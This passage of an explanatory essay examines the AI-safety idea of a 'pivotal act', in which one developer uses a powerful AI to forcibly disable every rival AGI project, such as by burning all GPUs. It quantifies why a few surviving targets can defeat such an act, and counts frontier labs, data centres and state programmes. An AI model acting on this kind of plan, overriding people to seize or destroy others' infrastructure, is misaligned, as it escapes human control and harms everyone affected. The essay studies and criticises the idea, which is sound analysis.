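# Why one surviving rival project can defeat a pivotal act: how small failure rates compound across many targets

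## What is a pivotal act, and why would it have to stop every rival?

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving the arrival of very powerful AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend. Other writers often use "pivotal act" more narrowly, for a plan in which one developer uses a powerful AI to shut down every other project that might build a dangerous one.

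People have objected to that plan on moral and political grounds. Another objection is that the shutdown has to reach every laboratory, computing site and state programme that matters. An attacker who is very likely to disable each one may still be unlikely to disable them all.

### The broad sense

Yudkowsky described the term in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site. Arbital's *Pivotal act* uses it to refer to "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, which makes a large negative difference over the same span. "Pivotal" originally covered both kinds of event, but this left researchers without a clear way to talk about winning moves in particular. By late 2021, they were reserving the word for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the probability of one.

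Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, one that people will be tempted to stretch and should not. He had in mind researchers whose project turns out to matter less than it first seemed, and who keep arguing that it is somehow relevant. A machine that proves theorems would advance mathematics, which helps alignment research, but it would be one input among many and would leave the world in as much danger as before. Curing cancer does not qualify either. He compared AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal.

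Several of Arbital's examples of pivotal acts do not disable anyone. In one, an AI with deliberately limited abilities makes it possible to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. They would have about 27 years to work on alignment for every day that passed outside, though they might still fail. Another is human intelligence enhancement strong enough to produce people qualitatively smarter than anyone alive. Only one example is directly about stopping others. It is an AI that can "prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences", ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

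Guarding the term did not work very well. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon (2022) recalled hearing the term only from 2020 onwards and seeing it spread after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021. Raemon thought most people had learned it from context without reading the definition. Some used it for anything that delayed AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using the time; otherwise it is only a postponement. For example, if a second plan will succeed provided that humanity survives for six years after AGI, then six years of delay is enough.

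### The narrow sense

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrew Critch criticized one kind of pivotal act, in which an AGI team forcibly shuts down all other AGI projects. By "forcibly" he meant violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication, so an act could be forcible without hurting anyone. He had heard dozens of people argue for such a plan. Some were joking or half joking, but at least a dozen stood by it when he pressed them. He added that the successful AI companies he talked to did not share the view.

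Both senses have been in use since then. LessWrong's *Pivotal acts*, an index of posts on the subject, includes a 2022 essay titled "Pivotal acts from Math AIs" and an October 2024 essay by Thomas Cederborg on whether shutting down all competing AI projects would gain much time.

The objection that small failure rates compound across many targets applies only to the narrow sense, in which the act must shut down every rival. Uploading fifty researchers may not work, and the uploaded researchers may fail to solve alignment, but neither task requires reaching every rival. From here on, "pivotal act" has the narrow meaning unless the text states otherwise.

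### Why its advocates thought it necessary

Yudkowsky's 2022 case for such an act starts from the spread of capability. Computer chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. He estimated that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too, and that weaker and weaker groups will follow. An agreement among the largest developers to hold back would therefore only delay the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

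On this view, building a safe AI and doing nothing more with it does not help either. An AI that is safe because it is too weak to do much is also too weak to stop the next developer from building something stronger. Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a single very large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI.

Yudkowsky also wrote that a pivotal act must be powerful enough that no other AGI destroys the world a year later. The year is approximate, since elsewhere in the same text he wrote of six months, two years and three years. The standard is demanding because it covers every rival. He imagined someone who stops Facebook AI Research, the laboratory of the company now called Meta, only for an open-source group to destroy the world a year later. The idea that a single missed rival defeats the purpose was therefore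 already part of the case for pivotal acts when critics adopted it.

His usual example was burning all GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run most large AI models. He offered it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would require, not as a recommendation, and he considered every pivotal act he knew of too far outside acceptable opinion to propose openly. A commenter on Critch's post pointed out that destroying the existing GPUs would not meet the standard, because factories would make more. The act therefore has to reach everywhere at the start and also last, which in this case means preventing new GPUs from being made.

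Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denied that the first team must stop them itself, since it could show outsiders what its systems can do and help them regulate. Yudkowsky answered with the example of gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. Governments had still not banned that work, even though its danger is far easier to see than the danger from AI. Another commenter judged that aiming for a unilateral act raises the chance of success by several orders of magnitude over aiming for joint action by governments, though he gave no calculation. Much of the support for pivotal acts rests on comparisons of this kind, in which the act looks feasible mainly because the alternatives look hopeless, so its feasibility should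 also be assessed on its own.

### The demand for "100% of adversaries"

In a long comment under Critch's post, one reader was surprised that a community so sceptical of regulation had not been equally sceptical about whether a pivotal act could be done at all. The commenter went through the acts people had suggested and looked for rivals that each would miss. A media campaign in the United States would hardly close a state programme in China. Threats would probably not move governments, and could provoke a police raid or a missile strike on the team that made them. Sabotage of computer systems would have to overcome isolated networks, varied software, and backups and spare machines stored offline. The commenter argued that successful attacks on individual companies therefore prove little, because "for your pivotal act you need to hit 100% of adversaries". The only precedent the commenter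 examined at length was Stuxnet, the sabotage software that damaged some of Iran's uranium centrifuges but left most of them running.

In the second half of the comment, the commenter answered the objection that a superhuman AI would think of something no commenter can foresee. The commenter wrote that intelligence shortens the time it takes to find a design but does much less to shorten the time it takes to build, test and repair it. In the commenter's own hardware and software work, finding a solution had taken less than 1% of the effort. The commenter added that ordinary electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive even before the chip shortage of the time, and that a large, strange construction project would draw the attention of competitors and the state well before it was ready.

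This is one engineer's testimony about conventional products, and it carries less weight for technologies that work quite differently. Another participant objected that self-replicating machines would be more like living things than factory goods and could grow from simple ingredients. The engineer agreed that this would be elegant but said that somebody still had to build the first one. The engineer did not deny that a superintelligence could eventually take over the world, but claimed that a period of visible preparation has to come first.

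Another reader thought the comment was partly beside the point because it focused on how a company could hide its plans from its own government, which wouldn't be a problem if a government or an alliance carried out the act. That objection is fair about secrecy, but a government would still have to reach other governments' projects, which may be the hardest to reach.

### The argument in premises

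The comment discusses examples and possible exceptions to each proposal, but its underlying general argument is easier to examine as a list. Here, a target is one laboratory, computing site or state programme that the act must disable. A survivor is a target that keeps or can soon regain the means to continue AI development.

1. One remaining project is enough for catastrophe.
2. There are many targets.
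3. Each target has some chance of surviving the act.
4. These chances are largely independent of one another.
5. Therefore the act is unlikely to succeed completely.

The chance of disabling every target depends on the number of targets, the chance of disabling each one, and whether those chances are independent. With 30 targets and an independent 95% chance of disabling each, the act disables all of them only about one time in five. The claim that one remaining project is enough to defeat the act adds a weakest-link condition, under which the whole effort fails if any part fails. Without that condition, an act that disabled 28 of 30 targets might count as a considerable success.

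People dispute every premise on the list. Whether one surviving project can defeat a pivotal act depends on what the project has left, how long it would need, and whether anyone could stop it in the meantime. Some researchers reject the idea of a single decisive act altogether. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, for example, has argued that aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period by advancing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. A commenter under Raemon's post compared AI to a nuclear power plant, where a heroic intervention can occasionally prevent disaster but most of the safety comes from many layers of defence that keep a failure from spreading. If the world had such layers, a surviving project would still have to get past them. A defender of pivotal acts replied that AGI has no real precedent, so general lessons about complex systems may not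 apply, and that humanity will die out unless it uses some new technology to prevent the spread of AGI.

The number of targets is uncertain because writers count different things. Yudkowsky referred in one place to half a dozen other would-be AGI builders and in another to all the GPUs in the world. The same act could therefore face six targets or many millions, and which count is used changes the odds far more than refining the individual probabilities does.

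Hardly anyone would claim that a target has no chance of surviving, but people disagree about how large the chance is, mostly because they disagree about how capable the attacking AI would be. Those who expect it to far exceed human ability may think the chance is so low that the plan would probably work even against many targets. Anyone who shares the commenter's view of engineering will put the chance much higher, at least for well-protected state programmes.

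The premise that is perhaps easiest to overlook is that the attempts to stop each project succeed or fail independently. The commenter stressed how much computer systems differ, which suggests that a method that works on one target may fail on the next for unrelated reasons. But AI projects also share suppliers and hardware designs, so one attack on something they all need could disable many of them at once. Connections between projects can also help them, since one that notices the attack early may warn the rest.

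## How quickly do small failure rates add up?

If the attempts on different targets succeed or fail independently, the chance of disabling every target is a simple product. Let p be the per-target success rate, meaning the probability that the act finds, reaches and disables one given target. The per-target failure rate, q, is 1 − p. Two attempts are independent when the outcome of one makes no difference to the odds of the other. With two targets, the act disables the first with probability p, and in a fraction p of those cases it disables the second as well, which gives p × p. Each further target multiplies the result by p again, so for N targets:

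chance of total success = p^N

If success rates differ between targets, the chance of stopping every target is the product of those rates, p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N. In the earlier example of 30 targets at 95% each, that chance is 0.95^30, or about 21%. These figures are illustrative. The arithmetic is the same for laboratories, computing sites or state programmes, provided that missing any one of them would defeat the act.

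Engineers use the same rule for machines. A series system fails as soon as any component fails. TU Delft's *System Reliability* gives the examples of a chain and a ring of dikes around a low-lying area. In *System of Independent Components*, Rausand derives the reliability of such a system by giving each component a variable that equals 1 if the component works and 0 if it does not. The product of these variables is 1 only when every component works, so its average is the system's reliability. If the components are independent, this average equals the product of the individual components' reliabilities. In a pivotal act, each attempt to disable a target is a component, which works if the attempt succeeds.

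### How many survivors to expect

The average number of survivors is N × q, which is 1.5 in the example. As Rausand notes for identical components, the number that work follows a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 30 targets, none survives 21% of the time, one survives 34% of the time, two 26%, three 13%, and four or more 6%. Most failures are therefore near misses. In about 60% of all cases, the attacker disables 28 or 29 of the 30 targets, which would be a major success by most military or commercial standards.

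When q is small, 1 − q is very close to e^(−q), where e ≈ 2.718, so the chance of total success is roughly e^(−Nq). In the example this gives 22% instead of 21%. The approximation is always slightly too high, and it gets worse as q grows, but it is useful because it depends only on Nq, the expected number of survivors. Ten targets that each have a 10% chance of surviving and a thousand that each have a 0.1% chance both leave one survivor on average, and the chances of total success are nearly the same (35% and 37%). For a 90% chance of total success, an attacker must reduce the expected number of survivors to about 0.1.

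Random breakdowns in machines follow the same pattern. If a machine has n identical parts that each fail at a constant rate λ, and it stops when any one of them fails, the probability that it is still working at time t is e^(−nλt), and its average life is 1/(nλ). A machine with a hundred such parts lasts on average a hundredth as long as a single part.

The chance of total success for several combinations is as follows:

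| Number of targets | p = 0.90 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 30 | 4% | 21% | 74% | 97% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Total success becomes less likely than not at 7 targets when p is 0.90, at 14 when it is 0.95, at 69 when it is 0.99 and at 693 when it is 0.999. The formula alone therefore does not support the critics' case against pivotal acts. Against 30 targets, their objection is very strong if the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each one, and fairly weak if the chance is 99.9%. Many people would describe both attackers as "almost certain" to disable a given target, so the phrase is too vague to settle whether the plan would work.

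### Working backwards from the required success rate

We can also work backward from the overall success rate that the attacker needs. Someone who thinks that a single survivor could end the human race would presumably want much better odds than one in five. For a 99% chance of disabling all 30 targets, p must be the thirtieth root of 0.99, or about 0.99967. The attacker could then fail only once in roughly 3,000 attempts, a failure rate about 150 times lower than the one in 20 in the example.

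For high overall success rates, the failure rate an attacker can allow per target is roughly the total acceptable risk of failure divided by the number of targets. A 1% total risk allows a failure rate of about one in 1,000 per target with 10 targets, one in 3,000 with 30, and one in 10,000 with 100. Accepting a lower chance of overall success allows much higher failure rates. A 90% chance of success against all 30 targets allows one failure in about 285 attempts, and an even chance allows about one in 44.

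To be 95% confident that its failure rate was no higher than one in 3,000, an attacker would need about 9,000 successes in a row under realistic conditions. Even at exactly that rate, 9,000 attempts would have about a 5% chance of containing no failure. Nobody could stage that many realistic attacks on AI projects, so any claim to such reliability has to rest on theory, simulation or a general belief about how capable the attacker is. That makes the claim hard to check, though it could still be true.

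### Several steps at each target

A single figure for p hides several tasks. The attacker has to know that the target exists and where it is, then get at it, and then do enough damage to stop its work. So p is itself a product:

p = chance of finding the target × chance of reaching it once found × chance of disabling it once reached

This multiplication does not require the steps to be independent, because each rate after the first is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, p is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%. Disabling all 30 targets takes 90 such steps, so the attacker would succeed only about 16% of the time. For a 99% chance of disabling them all, each step could fail only about once in 9,000 attempts.

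Dikes have the same structure. In TU Delft's example, the dike ring fails if any segment fails, and a segment can fail by sliding or by eroding, so each component of the series is itself a series. The difficulties that the LessWrong commenter raised affect different steps. Isolated networks make a target harder to reach, while backups and spare machines make it harder to disable for good. A state programme whose existence is secret would be a problem at the first step.

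Great strength at one step can't make up for weakness at another. A series system is never more reliable than its least reliable part, according to Auburn University course notes. If the attacker has only a 90% chance of finding a given programme, the chance of disabling it is at most 90%, however destructive the attack would be.

### The hardest targets dominate

Real targets would not all be equally difficult, but unequal success rates multiply the same way as equal ones. In an example from the University of Texas, a stereo has a CD player that works with probability 0.97, an amplifier with probability 0.99 and two speakers with probability 0.98 each, so the whole system works about 92% of the time. These parts have similar success rates, and the result would look different if a few were far worse.

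Suppose that 27 of the 30 targets are ordinary companies, each of which the attacker disables with probability 0.999, and that the other three are well-guarded state programmes at 0.80 each. The attacker has a 97% chance of disabling all the companies and a 51% chance of disabling all the state programmes. The chance of doing both is about 50%. Making success against the companies certain would raise the overall chance only to 51%. Raising the rate for a single state programme from 0.80 to 0.90 would bring it to 56%, and raising all three to 0.95 would bring it to 83%.

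Rausand's *Component Importance* describes one of several measures engineers use for how much a component matters. The mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed it in 1969, and it is the rate at which a system's reliability changes as the component's reliability changes. For a series system, lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, show that this equals the system's reliability divided by the component's, so the least reliable component always has the highest value. In the example, the values are fairly close, at 0.62 for a state programme and 0.50 for a company, but success against the state programme has far more room to improve. Making it certain would add more than 12 percentage points to the overall chance of success, while doing the same for one company would add about a twentieth of a point.

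Because the gap in Birnbaum's measure is modest, an error in estimating the success rate for an easy target does nearly as much harm as an equally large error for a hard one, and there are 27 easy targets. If the true success rate for each company were 0.99 instead of 0.999, the overall chance of success would fall from 50% to 39%. The hardest targets account for most of the risk of failure only if the others are as easy as the attacker believes.

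### Weakest links and best shots

A parallel system, the opposite of a series system, works as long as at least one component works. Engineers build one when they install a spare pump. If the components are independent, the system fails only when all of them fail, so its reliability is 1 minus the product of their failure rates. An AI developer's rivals form a parallel system without planning to. In the running example, each rival has only a 5% chance of surviving, but the chance that at least one survives is 79%. Birnbaum's measure is highest for the most reliable component in a parallel system. The rival most likely to survive, such as a well-guarded state programme, is therefore the one whose chance of survival most affects whether the attack succeeds.

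Economists make a similar distinction. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer compared ways that individual efforts can combine into a public good, which is something that benefits a whole community. The smallest effort determines the result under the weakest-link rule, and the largest does under the best-shot rule. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, illustrates both rules with the defence of a city. If one wall surrounds the city, safety may depend on the height of its lowest point, but if there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters. An attacker who must disable every AI project faces the weakest-link rule, while the rivals as a group face the best-shot rule.

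Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule is close to the product formula, except that adding links of equal strength does no harm, because a chain is exactly as strong as its weakest link. Under the product formula, each added link is another chance for something to go wrong, so the chain is weaker than any link in it. Varian found that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people are involved if effort is harder for some people than for others, since a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it especially hard. With identical people, the number made no difference. A longer list of AI projects would hurt an attacker in both ways, since it would add chances for bad luck and probably include a harder target.

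*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) models a deliberate attack, whereas Varian and Hirshleifer were mainly concerned with whether people do their share. An attacker and a defender simultaneously distribute forces among a set of targets, and whichever side commits more to a target wins it. In a best-shot network, the defender needs to hold only one target, so the attacker has to win them all. The defender does best by putting all its forces at one target, chosen at random. The attacker cannot know which one, so if it attacks at all, it must commit forces to every target. With 30 targets, the attacker can expect to come out ahead only if winning is worth more than 30 times as much to it as to the defender, or if its forces cost less than a thirtieth as much. If value and cost are equal on both sides, the attacker attacks only one time in 30.

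The model probably overstates how secure AI projects would be, since competing companies and governments don't share a defence force that they can secretly move between sites. It also assumes that attackers weigh gains against losses, and an attacker who believed the alternative was extinction might put an enormous value on winning. But it gives a rough idea of how large an advantage the attacker needs, which in this model grows in proportion to the number of targets.

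### When the formula applies

The product formula is exact only if the outcomes are independent, and Rausand warns that this assumption "is not always realistic". According to TU Delft, a series system is less likely to fail than the formula implies when its components tend to succeed or fail together. Links between AI projects could therefore help the attacker. The formula also covers only one attempt at each target, but an attacker might be able to strike the survivors again. The product must include every target, and a project unknown to the attacker multiplies it by a factor close to zero unless the attack happens to disable that project anyway.

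Finally, the formula assumes that any survivor would defeat the plan. Some survivors might be too small or too slow to build a dangerous AI before somebody stopped them. For systems that can tolerate some losses, engineers use what NIST, the US standards institute, calls an "r out of n" model, in which the system works if at least r of its n components do. If the act could tolerate one survivor among the 30 targets, its chance of success would rise from 21% to 55%. If it could tolerate two, the chance would be 81%.

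## How many targets are there?

The product formula depends on N, the number of targets, which the running example has so far assumed to be 30. Companies, computing sites and state programmes each need a separate count. Outsiders know most about companies that publicize their models, less about computing sites, and very little about military programmes.

### Organisations near the frontier

Researchers usually judge how close a developer is to the frontier by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The measure is imperfect because better algorithms produce better models from the same compute, but it correlates with performance, and outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, looked for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, about half of what it estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. As Epoch AI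 notes, the EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

By about mid-2025, Epoch had found 33 of these models from 12 organisations. Seven are American: Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI). Three are Chinese: ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu. The other two are Mistral in France and Aramco, the Saudi state oil company.

This list is approximate. When developers released too few details, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores, and in tests this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models probably fell below the threshold, but Epoch could not rule out that they had crossed it. One was Kling, a video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B narrowly missed the list at about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, although most people would consider Alibaba at least as serious an AI developer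 as Aramco, which is on it.

The list is also more than a year old, and other developers have probably crossed the threshold since. Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether the claim is technically plausible.

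A stricter threshold leaves far fewer developers. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had models on the 2025 list within a factor of ten of that, and Meta was still training its model. Epoch had no compute estimate for some other models on the list, but all of those came from OpenAI or Google, so they would not add a sixth developer. The same five companies appear in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute leading developers use.

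All five are American, and the wider field is concentrated in two countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's data up to August 2026 to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. Stanford's AI Index counts notable models of any size. Data Party THU's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* reports that the United States produced 50 of them in 2025, China 31, South Korea five, and Canada, France and Britain one each.

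### Lowering the threshold

The number of possible rivals grows quickly as the threshold falls. Researchers often measure AI hardware in H100s, NVIDIA chips that can each perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 30% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s would take about 14 weeks to repeat the Grok 4 run. In the same time, about 2,000 could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP, and about 20 could complete one of 10^23 FLOP.

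Very few organisations own 100,000 such chips, but a great many could buy or rent 20. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) uses the 10^23 threshold, which corresponds to training costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, an amount a well-funded university department could afford.

A model trained from scratch on so little compute would be far behind the frontier. But many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can continue training from there. The danger of such a restart depends on how far published models trail the best private ones. If anyone who can restart counts as a survivor, the targets include every operator of a medium-sized cluster, and there are at least hundreds of those.

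Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Epoch estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold roughly every 17 months. The number of organisations above 10^25 FLOP will therefore keep growing even if nobody catches up with the leaders. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise with the frontier, and the number above it could fall. A critic of pivotal acts could count 50 targets and a defender five, with both using Epoch's figures correctly.

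### Computing sites

In late November 2026, Epoch AI had data on 99 AI data centres with a combined computing capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. For comparison, New York City's electricity demand peaks at about 11 gigawatts. Epoch counts neighbouring buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or facility operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The largest site was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Most of the sites are in the United States, including 15 in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia.

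These figures change quickly. Epoch AI counted 86 sites in mid-September, according to its *AI data centers*, and part of the increase came from a wider search. Estimates for individual sites also change. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, ranked Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts. The later figure of 1,246 megawatts put it first.

American sites usually qualify for the database if they will have about 100 megawatts of computing capacity when complete, and the threshold is lower in other countries. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, 100 megawatts can power the equivalent of almost 120,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about three months. The 99 sites therefore reasonably approximate the known places where a developer could train a model of that size, now or when construction ends.

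Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. If the missing sites were as large on average as the known ones, there would be about 215 sites in total, or between 125 and 330 across that interval. The missing sites are probably smaller, because Epoch looks for the largest first. That would make the total higher, but fewer of the sites would be big enough for frontier training.

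A broader count gives several hundred targets. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. To qualify, a system needed at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading machine when it first became operational. In March 2025 that meant about 2,000 H100s, which by the arithmetic above is just enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP in 14 weeks. Measured by performance, 75% of the capacity was in the United States and 15% in China. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from less than 40% in 2019. Some of the 500 systems were only planned or not fully confirmed, but the paper estimates that its dataset covers just 10–20% of existing capacity, so the true number of systems is probably well above 500.

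The sites are more widely spread across countries than the shares of capacity suggest. Researchers at the University of Oxford counted the cloud regions of nine large providers. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres whose computing power customers can rent. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and that 24 of those countries had hardware suitable for training. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. The count leaves out smaller cloud companies and private clusters such as Colossus. An earlier pilot study, described in the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, found training hardware in the public clouds of 13 OECD countries in 2023.

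### Why organisations and sites cannot be added together

Adding 12 organisations to 99 sites would count much of the same hardware twice. Amazon owns the large site at New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses it. Oracle owns the site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, although SpaceXAI, a direct competitor, owns it. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and some of them rent large parts of their share to other developers.

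A single laboratory can also use many sites at once. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.0, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across several AI supercomputers. They expect this to become more common as companies struggle to find enough power in one place. Losing its largest site would set such a company back, but might not force it to stop.

A government may also have legal power over a data centre abroad through the company that runs it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the total investment. An act that relied on this legal power would therefore face fewer separate targets than the locations of the data centres suggest.

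The right unit to count depends on what the act does. An act that coerces managers has to reach every organisation, while one that destroys hardware has to reach their sites. The success rate also has to match the unit. Suppose an organisation has five sites and can continue its work from any one of them. An attacker that disables each site with an independent probability of 0.99 has a 0.99^5, or 95%, chance of disabling all five. An attack on thirty such organisations succeeds about 22% of the time, whether calculated from 30 organisations at 95% or 150 sites at 99%. Combining the 150 sites with the 95% rate for organisations would wrongly give 0.05%.

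### State and military programmes

Many governments talk openly about their AI programmes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a race to build national computing infrastructure and to train or adapt language models. These efforts are called "sovereign AI", a term with no settled definition. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists AI infrastructure in 13 jurisdictions, including a research centre in the Philippines that supports public-sector projects and a South Korean plan to combine public and private computing capacity.

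Few of these efforts are near the frontier. Pilz and colleagues found that governments and universities owned about 15% of AI supercomputer performance in 2025, and that most new national projects were small compared with the leading American systems. In mid-2023 the world's most powerful AI supercomputer was still a government machine, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It matched the performance of about 15,000 H100s, roughly 1% of Colossus 2's performance.

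China is harder to assess. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the country had 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023, but in 2022 it had stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the standard international ranking of supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues attribute the growing secrecy to American sanctions, which often followed Chinese announcements of new machines. Richardson and colleagues say that some countries deliberately underreport their computing projects, especially supercomputers.

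We can only guess how many military and intelligence programmes could train a frontier model. Such a programme might not have its own site, since it could rent or take over commercial capacity. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers. The United States and China are the obvious candidates for a serious programme, which suggests a minimum of two. The 24 countries with training hardware in the Oxford study are a generous maximum, though that count could miss a state that keeps its machines out of the public cloud.

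### How visible is a large site?

Frontier-sized sites are hard to hide from satellites. AI chips produce so much heat that cooling equipment usually covers the roof or surrounds the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists two other signs: rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Together, the three distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Epoch's researchers once knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found likely buildings, and matched them to an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana.

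The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia from land clearing in October 2023. In June 2025, coloured streaks in the images showed that cooling fans were turning at the first building. In May 2026, more streaks and a row of parked cars indicated that a second building was running. By August the site had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, enough to repeat the Grok 4 run in about four months.

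Huawei built the site openly, though. Construction began with an official ceremony, and the local government announced later milestones. Epoch usually learns of a data centre from company statements, news reports or other databases, then uses images and permits to work out its size. A secret site would leave no such public record, although it would still need power and cooling. Intelligence agencies presumably find more than Epoch does, but a careful public search has located only about half of the world's AI capacity, even though hardly anyone is trying to hide these sites.

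Smaller sites are much easier to miss. The 2,000 H100s needed for a run of 10^25 FLOP would draw about two to four megawatts, depending on how efficient the chips are. That is a few per cent of Epoch's usual capacity threshold for including an American site, and the chips could go into an existing building. Even large numbers of chips can sometimes escape notice. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious external fans, though Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in a single year. If most were H100s and their owners put them in one place, they would be enough for a run the size of Grok 4's.

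Satellite images also show little about who is using a site. Epoch says that rental agreements between AI companies and data-centre owners are often secret. A commercial data centre running a military project would look the same from above as one running a chatbot. Any count therefore needs a separate allowance for undisclosed programmes, because an attacker could know about every large building and still miss some projects.

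### Low, middle and high counts

The low count includes only the 12 organisations on Epoch's 2025 list. The middle count adds eight other developers that have probably trained a model of that size or soon will, with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Kuaishou and Meituan among the most likely. It also adds ten state programmes, some of them secret. Some evidence supports including the eight developers, but the figure of ten state programmes is a guess between the minimum of two and the maximum of 24.

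The high count assumes that anyone with a substantial cluster could restart from published weights. It uses the roughly 500 systems that Pilz and colleagues found. Some of these have the same owner and others are too old to matter much, but the dataset also misses most of the world's capacity.

| Count | What it includes | Total success at p = 0.95 | Total success at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 12 | Organisations known to have trained a model with 10^25 FLOP | 54% | 89% |
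| Middle: 30 | Those 12, eight likely additions and ten state programmes | 21% | 74% |
| High: 500 | AI supercomputers from which someone could restart | practically zero | 0.7% |

Thirty is a reasonable middle estimate for organisations and state programmes combined. With only two state programmes the total would be 22, and with 24 it would be 44. At a 95% success rate per target, the chance of stopping them all would be 32% for 22 targets and 10% for 44. At 99%, it would be 80% and 64%.

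A count of 30 targets is much too low for an act that has to destroy hardware site by site. The chance of destroying all 99 sites in Epoch's database is 0.6% at p = 0.95 and 37% at p = 0.99. If there are about 215 large sites, an attacker would need a 99.3% success rate at each one to match the 21% chance of total success in the running example.

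## How often have attackers disabled every target they aimed at?

The odds also depend on p, the chance of disabling one given target. Nobody has tried to shut down every AI project in the world, so evidence about p has to come from attacks on other things. The five campaigns below targeted centrifuges, criminals' servers, bombers, nuclear plants and spies. None disabled every target, though one missed only one man.

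| Campaign | Targets | Disabled | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | 8,692 Iranian centrifuges | About 1,000 (12%) | Most of the plant, whose output rose |
| TrickBot takedown, 2020 | 128 servers | 120 (94%) | Eight servers and the people who ran the network |
| Ukrainian drone attack, June 2025 | Five Russian air bases | Confirmed aircraft losses at two | Three bases and most of the bombers |
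| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | Four declared enrichment plants | Three, destroyed or badly damaged | One new plant in unknown condition, and possibly the uranium |
| British hunt for German spies, 1939–45 | Every agent in Britain | All but one | One agent, for about five months |

### Stuxnet

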